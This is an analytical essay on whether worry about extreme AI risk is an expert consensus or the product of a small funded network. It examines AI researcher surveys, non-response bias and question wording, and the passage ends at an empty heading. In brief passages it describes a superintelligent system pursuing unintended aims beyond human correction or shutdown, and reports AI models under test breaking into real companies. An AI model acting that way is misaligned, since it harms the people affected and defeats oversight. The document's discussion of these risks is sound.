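# Is concern about AI risk a mainstream consensus or the view of a small influential network?

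## What is the dispute, and what would count as a consensus?

Extreme AI risk is the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) causes human extinction, permanent loss of human control, or a catastrophe of similar scale. Researchers and writers have argued for more than twenty years about whether it deserves attention. A second argument has since developed about how many people worry about it and how they came to worry.

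By one account, concern about AI risk is now mainstream. Aaron Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley charity that warns against building AI far smarter than people. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), he cited a survey of AI researchers whose median answer was "something like a 10% chance that this technology kills us all". Politicians and executives now voice similar concerns. In November 2026, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Meta's chief AI officer warned that humanity may lose control of self-improving AI, and a member of Congress, Yassamin Ansari, called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

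The other description is that a small network made a fringe idea look ordinary. In Techdirt's *2023: The Year Of AI Panic*, Nirit Weiss-Blatt described a "well-oiled 'x-risk' machine" ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), funded by half a billion dollars from effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good per unit of money or effort. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* says two communities shape the discussion: effective altruists and the rationalists, an online subculture devoted to clear reasoning. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen has spoken of "propaganda" paid for with "unaccountable dark money".

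The critics blame different people for the concern about AI risk. Andreessen blames those who want to slow AI companies down. Philip Ball, in Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, blames the industry, which in his view has spent years teaching the public to believe in machines too powerful to understand.

### What the worry is about

Present harms are the damage that AI already does or soon could do, such as misinformation, surveillance, bias and job loss. Ball's list includes copied creative work, data centres' energy use and the industry's political power. Unlike these harms, extreme risk is usually described as requiring a machine that outwits its makers. The usual account starts with superintelligence, which the advocacy group AlgorithmWatch defines as a hypothetical system with cognitive abilities beyond those of humans in most domains. The system pursues aims that its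 developers did not intend, and people can no longer correct it or switch it off.

The two kinds of worry overlap. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, count AI-assisted biological weapons among the routes to an extreme catastrophe, while Ball lists them with the dangers that don't require superintelligence. Answers to a survey question about "catastrophe" may therefore include both kinds of worry.

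People who reject warnings of human extinction often still worry about AI. The computer scientist Yann LeCun told TVW that the biggest danger is centralised control of AI, because AI will eventually filter everything people read. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, accepts "many real risks" and complains that talk of the end of the world has made matters worse. The dispute matters in practice to such critics. Jack Stilgoe, a scholar of science policy whom Ball quotes, thinks that rules written for an imagined future will leave the companies' existing power untouched. If the worry is widely shared, though, governments that ignore it are ignoring their own experts and voters.

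### A short history

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000, under another name, to speed up the development of advanced AI. In 2005 its staff turned to the dangers. Campos and Schiff recount that MIRI and the philosopher Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford produced most of the influential early writing on the subject.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) became a best-seller. The first large grants followed, including $10 million from Elon Musk to the new Future of Life Institute in 2015 and a programme of grants from the foundation Open Philanthropy starting in 2016.

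OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022 brought AI and its dangers to the attention of a public that had read none of this. In 2023, two open letters and AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's resignation from Google drew months of news coverage.

Attention cooled after that. *The AI doomers are getting doomier* (2025) attributes the lull to chatbots that still gave absurd advice in 2024 and to executives who had begun to call China the greater threat. As late as March 2026, Transformer estimated that a San Francisco protest against the AI race drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people.

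Alarm about AI risk rose again in the summer and autumn of 2026, after AI models under test had broken into real companies. Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, traces the September alarm to Jacob Coxon, who resigned from the AI company Anthropic on 8 September, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". His colleague Evan Hubinger then estimated the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years at more than 10%. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*, reported that Paul Christiano, who once led safety research at OpenAI, spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon.

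### Consensus, majority, mainstream, influential

Much of the dispute arises because people use "consensus", "majority", "mainstream" and "influential" interchangeably. A consensus is agreement by a large majority of a defined group on a stated claim, so anyone who uses the word should specify both the group and the claim. A majority is only more than half. A view is mainstream in a group when many ordinary members and institutions hold it or take it seriously, even if most of the group disagree. A view is influential when it changes what people decide, however few believe it.

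Coxon's resignation message shows how easily these terms are confused. He wrote that "the people building AI" earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. That is a claim about what a group believes, and Marcus grants that Coxon, after three years inside OpenAI and Anthropic, can describe thinking that is common there, though presumably not universal. At most, his testimony shows that the view is mainstream in two companies. It can't establish a consensus among AI researchers in general, and it is no evidence that the belief is correct.

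The survey figures need the same care. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, wrote that the question of extinction has moved from the margins to "mainstream scientific and policy debate", which is a claim about what people discuss. He also reanalysed 1,321 answers to the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), a large survey of AI researchers by the research group AI Impacts. On its general question about extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment, the median answer was 5%. At least half of those who answered therefore gave a chance of one in twenty or more, and that is a majority for taking the risk seriously. But the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%, so there was no consensus on the size of the risk. (Scher's 10% is double the median for this wording. A good deal depends on which question one quotes.)

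The two descriptions are partly compatible. Calling the concern a mainstream consensus is mainly a claim about how many people share it, while calling it the view of a small influential network is mainly a claim about who paid for it, argued for it and brought it to everyone else's attention. A handful of staff can campaign against drunk driving, which nearly everyone already opposes, or for a cause that almost nobody outside their office cares about. Surveys are evidence of how widely the concern is shared, and grants, careers and the order of events are evidence of where it came from, but neither kind of evidence can replace the other. The descriptions conflict only on whether the concern would shrink back to a few enthusiasts if the network's money and people disappeared.

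### Four tests

People described as "concerned about AI risk" range from those who barely care to those who devote their careers to the problem. Four tests, applied to one group at a time, distinguish these levels of concern.

1. Is the risk real? This asks only whether people accept that AI could cause such a catastrophe. It is cheap to pass, because "could" commits nobody to much.
2. How likely is it? An answer needs a date as well as a number. Hubinger's 10% covers one decade, whereas Scher's 10% has no end date.
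3. How high does it rank? People can place it among other worries on a list. Better still, they can name their worries unprompted, which measures salience, the place an issue has in someone's mind when nobody has just mentioned it.
4. What would people give up to reduce it? The price might be money, delayed medicines or, in the terms President Trump prefers, a lead over China.

A single piece of evidence rarely covers all four tests. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, one of the two 2023 letters, called for making the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories took a position on the first and third tests, but did not give a probability or say what they would give up to reduce the risk.

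These tests can give very different results for the same group, as an invented example shows. Suppose an association surveys its 400 hospital managers, and 320 of them (80%) agree that advanced AI could cause human extinction. That is a consensus, so the group passes the first test. The median manager puts the chance at 2% this century. When asked without prompting for their three biggest worries, the managers write down staffing, budgets and cyberattacks, and only 8 mention extinction from AI. When given a list of ten worries about AI, they rank extinction ninth. The group therefore fails the third test. On the fourth, 280 managers support strict international rules on AI, but only 60 do once they are told that the rules would delay new diagnostic software by two years.

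A campaigner could say that four in five hospital managers accept the risk of extinction from AI, and a critic could reply that two in a hundred worry about it. Both would be right. The managers' answers are consistent, since a person may think a disaster is possible but unlikely, and regard it as somebody else's job. Someone else with the same 2% estimate might multiply it by eight billion lives, get an expected loss of 160 million, and put AI at the top of the list. So the second test doesn't settle the third, since a person who gives a low probability may still care about the risk.

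### Epistemic communities

Political scientists have a more neutral term for the kind of network that the critics describe. Peter Haas (1992), in *Introduction: Epistemic Communities and International Policy Coordination*, defined an epistemic community as a network of professionals with recognised expertise in some domain and an authoritative claim to knowledge that policy needs. Its members share four things:

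- values that give them a reason to act
- beliefs about what causes the problem and which policies would help
- standards for judging what counts as knowledge
- a common policy project

These experts gain influence when officials face a problem they cannot judge for themselves. Officials often admit this and ask for help only after a crisis. The experts interpret the problem for them, and officials come to rely on that interpretation. Some of the experts take government posts, and their view becomes established in the institutions. Haas added that experts sometimes produce the shock themselves, when a finding reaches the news and alarms both the public and officials.

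Haas also distinguished epistemic communities from scientific disciplines and interest groups. Members of a discipline may share methods and causal beliefs, but they lack a common set of values about what to do. An interest group keeps to its cause even when the facts undermine it, whereas Haas thought members of an epistemic community would withdraw from the debate. In the international argument over whaling, the whale scientists were the epistemic community, while the industry's managers and the environmental campaigners were not.

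*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* applies the term to the AI safety field, meaning the researchers, charities, funders and company teams who say they work to reduce extreme AI risk. It traces how this community sustains itself through web forums, career advice, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions. Its definition is looser than Haas's, requiring shared values and shared methods of producing knowledge but not recognised expertise, which is what the critics say the field lacks. Campos and Schiff relay the complaint that only a minority at MIRI and the Oxford institute had a technical background in AI. Supporters can reply that Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, have since endorsed the concern.

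Haas's other conditions fit unevenly. Members clearly share values, but their causal beliefs are less uniform, since they disagree about how hard it is to make AI safe and whether companies such as Anthropic reduce the danger or add to it. It is hard to tell whether members would withdraw if the facts went against them, because the predicted event has never happened, though one group, MIRI, reversed course in 2005 after changing its mind about causes. It is also unclear how broadly the concept applies. Haas did not require his experts to be natural scientists, but most later research kept to groups of scientists, according to Cross (2013) in *Re-thinking Epistemic Communities Twenty Years Later*.

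Even a perfect fit with Haas's description would not settle the main dispute. Haas's cases included a small, organised group of specialists who pressed governments to protect the ozone layer, shaped policy, and were right about the chemistry.

### The comparison with climate science

Climate science is the obvious model for measuring a consensus. Researchers read the abstracts of thousands of papers and counted how many accepted or rejected the claim that human activity is warming the planet. Others surveyed climate scientists about the same claim. Both methods work because the claim is factual and concerns warming that is already under way and that thermometers can measure.

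Counting papers would reveal little about whether experts agree on extreme AI risk, since most AI papers take no position on extinction. Surveys are possible, but they collect judgements about an unprecedented future event from people who are skilled at building AI systems and may not be especially good at prediction. Kauk notes that superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting events, give estimates of this risk that differ from those of domain experts by roughly a factor of ten. Environmentalists can also track carbon dioxide or water quality from year to year, as Campos and Schiff point out, but the AI safety field has no comparable measure.

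The contrast is a little less stark than this. People can agree that humans are warming the planet but disagree about how bad the damage will be, which also calls for judgement about the future. Part of the case for concern about AI, meanwhile, is a claim about the present. When Scher told TVW that "we don't know how to do that safely", he was describing the current state of engineering knowledge, and a survey could ask specialists whether they agree, much as climate surveys do.

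Agreement is also better evidence when people reach it independently. Kauk put the ESPAI question to 241 large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower spread than among the human researchers' answers. Almost a fifth of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts, forecasters or similar sources. Kauk thinks the models were largely echoing their training data, including published polls, and he warns that they may convey a consensus that does not exist among humans. Human respondents who have read the same few books and published polls could converge for much the same reason, and a tally of their answers would not reveal it.

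## How likely do AI researchers think a catastrophe is?

Most of the percentages people quote in this dispute come from ESPAI, the survey whose 2023 answers Kauk reanalysed. Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, has run it four times. She explains her methods and answers her critics in AI Impacts' *FAQ* about the survey.

Her team writes to everyone who has recently published at certain leading venues and whose address it can find, rather than choosing experts by reputation. The venues for the 2016 and 2022 rounds were NeurIPS and ICML, two major machine learning conferences, according to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). In 2023 the team added three conferences and a journal, which brought the number of invitations to about 20,000.

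An "AI researcher" in ESPAI is therefore anyone with a recent paper at one of these venues, on any subject. A specialist in image recognition counts as much as someone who studies how to keep AI systems under control, and people who don't publish are left out. According to the Hungarian news site Portfolio, the researchers who ran the survey think it probably underrepresents staff at frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable models), because those companies now publish less at these venues.

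The invitation describes the topic as "the future of AI progress" and does not mention risk. The team pays respondents about $50 each and sends many reminders.

### The question and its variants

The general question is how likely future progress in AI is to cause human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. About half of the 2023 respondents saw it, and the rest saw one of two variants, with the wordings assigned at random. The hundred-year variant adds the deadline "within the next 100 years". The loss-of-control variant specifies a narrower cause, "human inability to control future advanced AI systems".

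Every respondent also answers a separate question about how good or bad high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will be for humans. ESPAI defines HLMI as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The worst outcome listed is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

In 2023 the median was 5% on the general question, the hundred-year variant and the HLMI question, and 10% on the loss-of-control variant. Losing control of AI is only one of the ways in which AI could destroy or disempower humanity, so its probability can't be higher than that of all the ways combined. Different people answered each version, so no individual gave contradictory answers, but two random samples of the same population should not produce a higher median for the narrower question. A few words of difference can double the median, probably because naming a mechanism makes a disaster easier to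 picture.

Wording affects ESPAI's date estimates even more. Portfolio reports that researchers in the 2024 round gave 2042 as the year by which HLMI has a 50% chance of existing, but 2098 as the year by which every occupation could be automated. Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every job, so the 56-year gap is hard to explain. The gap was 69 years in 2023. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, treats the gap as evidence of strong framing effects in expert surveys generally.

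### Four rounds

AI Impacts has kept the wording of its survey almost identical from round to round, so the results are comparable over time. It began the 2024 round that December but did not release the results until September 2026, in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

| Year | Venues | Respondents | Response rate | Median chance of extinction or similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2 | 352 | somewhat above 15% | 5% (HLMI question) |
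| 2022 | 2 | 738 | about 17% | 5%, 5% and 10% on three questions |
| 2023 | 6 | 2,778 | 15% | 5% on three questions, 10% on one |
| 2024 | 6 | 1,580 | 10% | 10% (general question) |

The 10% that Scher cited on television matches both the newest answers to the general question and the older answers to the loss-of-control variant.

The median doubled in fourteen months, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. The share of researchers who gave at least 10% also changed less than the median. In 2023 it was between roughly 41% and 51%, depending on the variant, according to a passage of the paper quoted by IFLScience. In 2024, with the three variants pooled, it was 51%. Many people probably choose round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so a modest shift in opinion could move the median from one to the other. The response rate also fell by a third, so part of the change may be due to differences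 in who answered.

Researchers answered both rounds more than a year before the incidents of summer 2026 and the resignations that followed, so those events cannot have caused their answers.

### Why the mean is so much higher than the median

Reports of the survey often confuse the median with the mean. IFLScience called the 2023 median of 5% the "mean prediction", although the mean was more than three times as high.

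Suppose ten researchers answer the general question with 0, 1, 2, 5, 10, 10, 14, 20, 40 and 80 per cent. The two middle answers are both 10, so the median is 10%. The answers add up to 182, so the mean is 18.2%. These invented answers give almost the same median and mean as the 2024 round. Seven of the ten answers are below the mean, and the two highest make up 120 of the 182 points. If the answer of 80 were 20 instead, the mean would fall to 12.2% and the median would not change.

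The median better describes a typical respondent, but the mean may be more useful to someone who wants a single probability to act on. A minister who can't tell which of the ten respondents is right might treat each as equally likely to be, and the chance of catastrophe is then the mean, 18.2%. However, the mean gives the most influence to the most extreme answers, which may be the least considered.

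The researchers' estimates vary widely, which neither average shows. In the 2024 round, a quarter of them gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the commentator Richard Hanania takes these figures to mean that "the field can't agree on anything" and that outsiders have no expert consensus to defer to. One of his readers replied that a 2% chance of extinction and a 17% chance call for much the same policy, a great effort to reduce the risk.

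Hanania is right about the size of the risk. But the same quartiles imply that at least three quarters of the researchers who answered put the chance of such a catastrophe at 1% or more. That comes close to a consensus on the first of the four tests, whether the risk is real. It is less clear that they pass the second test in any useful sense, because the general question has no date and the answers range from zero to near certainty.

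### The people who did not answer

These percentages describe only the people who replied. For the 2024 round, the team wrote to 19,874 addresses and received 2,052 replies. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. Of those, 1,489 answered one of the three extinction questions, and 51% of that group, about 759 people, gave a probability of at least 10%.

Non-response bias is the error that arises when people who answer a survey differ in their views from those who do not. If none of the non-respondents would have given an answer of 10% or more, the 759 respondents who did would be about 4% of those invited. If all of the non-respondents would have, the share would be about 96%. These limits are rough, since some of the addresses belonged to people who should not have been on the list. Neither limit is plausible, but the arithmetic alone does not rule out any share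 between them.

A more useful calculation supposes that worried researchers, meaning those who would give at least 10%, are more likely to reply than the rest.

- If they are twice as likely, the true share is about 34% and not 51%.
- If they are three times as likely, it is about 26%.
- If they are five times as likely, it is about 17%.

The same test works for the median. If people who would answer above 1% were three times as likely to reply as everyone else, the true median would be about 1%. That is well below the reported median, but a quarter of the field would still give the catastrophe at least a one in ten chance.

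Is an imbalance of that size likely? Grace's team made several checks, mostly on the 2023 round, when the response rate was 15%.

Unworried researchers did not give up when they met questions about extinction. Of those who answered anything, 95% finished the survey, and almost everyone answered some version of the extinction question. Even in the worst case Grace considers, where everyone who left early or skipped a question was among the least worried, the median stays at 5%.

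The survey may also have drawn a disproportionate number of people from the AI safety field. Grace thinks they were probably keener than average to take part, and a handful wrote to make sure colleagues had received an invitation. But only 10.3% of respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social effects of machines smarter than humans, which roughly limits how many could have come from the field. Her best check is the median among respondents who had thought about the subject only a little or very little, which was also 5%.

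The team also compared respondents with non-respondents on public details such as sex and place of study. Women replied at about two thirds of the average rate, and they expected less extreme outcomes in both directions. People who took their first degree in Asia also replied less often, and those who did reply gave higher probabilities of catastrophe, so their low response rate lowers the result. The result could also be too low because, as *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* warns, such surveys may attract people who are optimistic about what the field can achieve.

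A clearly self-selected sample gave much higher estimates than ESPAI's respondents. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience at a Harvard University event a slightly altered version of ESPAI's general question. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40% to 60% band, and the mean was 50.5%. Self-selection may not explain the whole gap, because the audience answered more than two years after the researchers surveyed in 2023 and their question included an extra qualification. Still, if ESPAI had mainly attracted people who care about extinction, its answers would probably be closer to the audience's.

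All this makes it hard to believe that activists produced the result. It is weaker evidence about sceptics who refuse to take part, because the checks on respondents miss anyone who thinks the subject is nonsense and deletes the email. Grace knows of a few such cases. When the team asked non-respondents in 2024 for their reasons, only twelve replied, and two of them objected to the consequences they expected from this kind of research.

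If response rates differed by up to a factor of three in either direction, the true share of researchers who give at least 10% would be between 26% and 76%. A share outside that range looks unlikely given the checks, though this is a judgement. The share could be measured better. In a forum discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, a critic estimated that the team had paid respondents a total of $138,000, and proposed writing to a random 4,000 researchers instead and offering each $100. Grace also says that paying some respondents more is one way to estimate the remaining bias.

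The response rate is low but not unusual. Grace cites an analysis of 199 surveys that found a median rate of 26% and an expected rate of about 10% for surveys with more than 20,000 invitations. A comparable survey of AI researchers led from University College London had a rate of 4%.

### Do the questions presuppose the danger?

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported a complaint that ESPAI may have been biased toward alarmism. Computer scientist Thomas Dietterich declined to take part, objecting that the questions assume the danger they are meant to measure.

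The objection has some force against the HLMI question, which assumes that such machines will be built and asks how good or bad they will be. It has less force against the general question, because a researcher who thinks the danger is imaginary can enter 0%, and some did. The survey also did not make everyone pessimistic. AI Impacts reported that 68% of respondents in the 2023 round thought HLMI was more likely to turn out well than badly, although nearly half of that group gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

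Grace replies that critics misunderstand what the survey contains. Half the respondents answered questions about everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before any question mentioned extinction. Her team also tested the questions on volunteers, who thought aloud as they answered, and it asks about extinction in several ways because wording matters.

Even with these precautions, a person who has never considered the matter may write a small number like 5 in an empty percentage box to mean "very unlikely". In a 2023 study by Karger and colleagues, which Grace discusses, some people first read examples of rare events, such as a one in 300,000 chance of death by lightning, and then answered in the form "one in X". Their estimates of extinction were almost a million times lower than those of people who answered in the ordinary way.

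Grace doubts that this explains ESPAI's results. She thinks someone who meant one in a million would write 0 or 1, not 5, and that the many answers of 20% or 50% are even harder to read as meaning "practically never". She adds that only one study has found the effect, and that respondents who had thought a lot about the subject gave similar or slightly higher numbers. Her point about the 20% and 50% answers is good, but the one about people who had thought a lot is weaker, since people may think about AI risk because it worries them. Nobody has repeated the lightning experiment on AI researchers, so we don't know how many of the 5% answers would change.

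### Does AI Impacts want a particular answer?

AI Impacts is part of the community whose concern it measures. Grace acknowledges its links to the AI safety field, and the web page announcing the 2024 results also promotes her post "Understand why AI is a doom-risk in 39 captivating minutes". Critics can fairly ask whether AI Impacts, whose funders share its outlook, would publish a reassuring result as readily as an alarming one.

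Grace answers that funding for this work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money goes to respondents, to reduce bias. She says it would be strange to spend $100,000 on removing a bias and then put it back. In 2022 she sent invitations under several affiliations and logos, including those of Oxford and MIRI, and found no systematic effect on response rates, though she concedes this was not a careful experiment.

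Her remark about easy money will not reassure people who think a rich network created the concern. But a stake in the result is a reason to inspect the method, and AI Impacts makes that easy by publishing its questions and offering a reanalysis of the 2023 data with open code on its site. The *Journal of AI Research* has published both the 2016 survey and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports the 2023 survey. The strongest remaining suspicion is about the choice of questions, and the best test of it would be a survey by people with no stake in the subject.

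### Other groups and other definitions of catastrophe

Unlike ESPAI, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) panel puts the same questions to AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public, and later checks how accurate their predictions were. In spring 2026 it asked how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population, or more than 800 million people. In an analysis that Insider.gr published in Greek, Bloomberg called FRI's polls the best attempt it knew of to answer whether AI will kill everyone. Bloomberg's own answer was "probably not", though it considered the odds still worryingly high.

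FRI's and ESPAI's definitions overlap, but each covers outcomes the other excludes, so subtracting one group's percentage from the other's would be misleading. If terrorists used AI to design a virus that killed a billion people, and the survivors rebuilt, that would meet FRI's definition but probably not ESPAI's. Only ESPAI's definition covers AI systems taking permanent control of the world without killing anyone.

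Superforecasters have in the past put the risk of extinction from AI at about a tenth of the experts' figure, the gap that Kauk noted. Yet recent results suggest that they expect faster progress than the experts do. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports when superforecasters, experts and members of the public expected an AI model to succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028, the median expert 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. If superforecasters still think catastrophe is much less likely, the reason must be what they expect to happen after AI becomes capable, such as whether people would notice the danger and stop it.

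Experts' estimates are higher when "catastrophe" is defined more broadly. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) is a Delphi study, in which experts answer the same questions over several rounds. In late 2025, its 272 experts rated 24 risks from AI and gave 18 of them a more than 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes by 2030. But "catastrophic" could mean either a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, as much as a single severe hurricane can cause, so these estimates are almost no guide to the risk of extinction.

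The Delphi study also separated two scenarios that ESPAI combines. Under business as usual, 18 risks were above 10%, but that number fell to five when the experts assumed that governments and companies would take practical precautions. ESPAI respondents have to guess how the world will respond to the danger before giving a number. A respondent who answers 2% may think AI is harmless, or may think it is very dangerous but that governments will restrain it in time.

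Smaller surveys from autumn 2026 show that researchers were still divided after the summer's incidents. *Svenska Dagbladet*, a Swedish newspaper, asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the chance of extinction or a comparable permanent loss of human control before 2050. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that three mathematics professors at Chalmers University in Gothenburg put the chance at 60% to 80%, while others called it low and the evidence very weak. Another group said too little is known to estimate the chance, a view that ESPAI has no good way to record because it collects numerical estimates.

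In October the news site Cybernews surveyed 103 people who had published on AI or contributed to papers about it. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving system would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, another 33% found it somewhat plausible, and 8% found it not at all plausible. The sample is small and "plausible" is not a probability, so these figures cannot show whether opinion has changed since December 2024.

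### How much a researcher's estimate is worth

Grace calls the answers rough estimates and sees little reason to think they are highly reliable. She notes that they differ so widely that most must be far from correct.

She gives two reasons for asking for these estimates. First, every policy on AI, including doing nothing, rests on some guess about the future, and the guesses of many fairly well-informed people may be better than those of whoever happens to be in charge. Second, she recalls that people used to say nobody who works in AI worries about extinction. If that were true, the public would have good reason to relax. ESPAI's answers refute it even if every estimate is wrong, because the claim was about what researchers believe. Non-response bias would have to be implausibly large for the claim to be true.

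The answers are a less reliable guide to what researchers fear. The extinction questions also cover "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and Grace suspects that many respondents have something other than literal extinction in mind. Several described other outcomes in their comments. So a newspaper that reports a 10% chance that AI will "wipe out humanity" overstates what the researchers said, though the survey doesn't show by how much.

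## How high do AI researchers rank it among their worries?

*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), a study by a team at University College London (UCL), asked respondents, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" About 3% of the answers concerned existential risk. Respondents had to name the danger themselves, whereas those answering ESPAI's extinction questions read a description of it and add a number.

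### Who answered

The UCL team found researchers to survey through arXiv, a website where scientists post papers, often before a journal has accepted them. It collected papers posted between January 2020 and February 2024 in four branches of computer science and listed 165,226 authors. In June 2024 it wrote to 99,516 of them, picked at random, and offered no payment. The list is broader than ESPAI's because it includes people who apply AI in other sciences and social scientists who study it.

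The team reports a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. About 5% of the people invited finished it, and the analysis uses 4,260 responses, about 4% of those invited. More than three quarters of these respondents worked at universities or research organisations, so staff at frontier developers have little influence on the results.

O'Donovan and colleagues accept that people who like answering such questions are unlikely to be perfectly typical. An unpaid survey from a department that studies science and society may appeal most to researchers who already care about bias or misuse. But only a very large imbalance would change the finding that few researchers worry most about extinction. If those researchers were only a third as likely to reply as everyone else, their true share would still be just under 10%.

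### What they wrote

The open question drew 3,718 answers. The team tried sorting them with software but found the results unhelpful, so they read the answers instead. One researcher sorted a tenth of the answers into 65 categories, and the team then settled on 51. An answer that raised several worries could go into up to three categories.

| Worry | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
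| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Jobs | 7.1% |
| Public misunderstanding of AI | 5.4% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Bias | 4.5% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Development of superintelligent or sentient AI | 2.0% |
| Human disempowerment | 1.0% |

Existential risk came sixteenth on the full list of worries, and more researchers cited hype than extinction. Nearly a quarter of the answers were about what people will do with AI, whether through malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use.

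The 3% figure depends partly on how the team defined its categories. "Alignment and control", which covers keeping AI in line with human values and under human control, is a separate category. Adding it to existential risk, superintelligent AI, disempowerment and a vague category called "safety" gives 12%. That total is generous, because one answer can fall into several categories and a researcher can worry about control without worrying about catastrophe. Ananya Karanam, the main coder, says in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that judgement shaped the categories and that the 3% figure "doesn't tell the full story". She thinks the language of existential risk has spread from a niche Silicon Valley ideology to more mainstream use, even though the fear itself remains a small part of what researchers report.

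### The case against asking for probabilities

O'Donovan's team chose an open question because it objects to ESPAI's approach. It argues that ESPAI treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, that a single probability hides how uncertain and divided they are, and that a question about extinction doesn't let them describe AI's risks in other terms. The team also cites a prediction from the sociology of technology that people who work closest to a technology are less sure about it than people one step removed.

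The point about privileged access is hard to dispute, and Grace largely concedes it. The complaint about hidden disagreement is weaker, because ESPAI publishes the spread of its answers, which is how we know that researchers disagree so much. An open question also frames the answers, because asking for only one worry leaves out most respondents' second and third worries.

If researchers have no privileged access to the future, their silence about extinction is no better as evidence than their percentages. The survey can therefore show that few researchers put extinction first, but not that they are right. O'Donovan and colleagues nonetheless conclude that policymakers and researchers should work on risks that already concern the public, "rather than speculating on future potential risks".

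The team also infers that researchers tend to see AI as "normal technology" rather than potential superintelligence. But 51% of its respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is inevitable. The survey didn't define AGI, which roughly means AI that matches people at most tasks. Even among those who agreed, only 5% named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed.

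Stilgoe, the critic of rules written for an imagined future, co-wrote the paper, so the UCL team has a stake in the result too. Readers can check the method because the paper lists every category with an example answer.

### How 3% and 10% fit together

The UCL team collected its answers in June and July 2024, and AI Impacts ran its latest round that December. A shift in opinion between the two surveys is therefore unlikely to explain why so few people in one named extinction first while the median estimate of its probability in the other was 10%. Portfolio offers the simpler explanation that people can consider an extreme risk far from negligible while giving other problems priority in everyday life.

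Marta, an invented researcher, writes software that reads hospital scans. In July, she takes a survey on what one thing most worries her about AI. A faked recording of a local politician went round her town last month, so she types "fake videos before elections", and the survey team files her answer under misinformation. In December, she takes a second survey, on how likely AI is to cause human extinction or something similarly permanent. She has read some of the arguments and can't find the mistake in them, but she doubts the conclusion, so she enters 10%.

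Marta's two answers are consistent. In July she picked something that is already happening and will almost certainly happen again next year, while in December she estimated the probability of an outcome someone else had picked. She was thinking of the next century, and 10% over a hundred years is only about one in a thousand per year. She would have said extinction if asked which AI disaster would be the worst, but neither survey asked that. If every researcher answered as Marta did, extinction would be no one's top worry in the July survey, and its median probability in the December survey would be 10%.

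Marta's position is still odd. A patient who believed she had a one in ten chance of dying in an operation would surely mention it if someone asked what worried her about going into hospital. A critic can fairly suspect that Marta answered 10% only because the question required a number. But people do live this way with large risks they can't influence. Someone may think a nuclear war this century quite possible and still spend the week worrying about the rent. To find out which explanation is right, someone would have to ask the same researchers both how likely they think the risk is and what worries them.

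### Choosing from a list

Another part of ESPAI comes closer to a ranking. Respondents read a list of scenarios for the next thirty years and say how much concern each deserves. According to Portfolio, these are the shares of the 2024 respondents who thought a scenario deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern:

- AI makes it easier to spread false information, such as deepfakes: 83%
- AI helps to manipulate public opinion on a large scale: 77%
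- dangerous groups gain powerful tools such as engineered viruses, authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations, or inequality grows: 69% to 72% each
- a powerful AI has badly set goals: 46%

The order resembles UCL's, with misinformation well above AI escaping control. But 46% of researchers considered loss of control serious here, compared with the 3% who named it first in UCL's survey, because respondents saw a list of scenarios and could express concern about as many as they liked.

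About 70% of researchers see serious cause for concern in the possibility of a pandemic that begins with AI-designed viruses, which could be a catastrophe on the scale of extreme AI risk. Counting only fears of rogue AI therefore understates how many researchers worry about very large disasters.

The percentages also don't show how any one person ranks the dangers. A researcher who is extremely concerned about badly set goals and substantially concerned about deepfakes counts once toward each total. The list shows that concern about false information is more widespread, but not whether it is more intense.

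### What researchers want done

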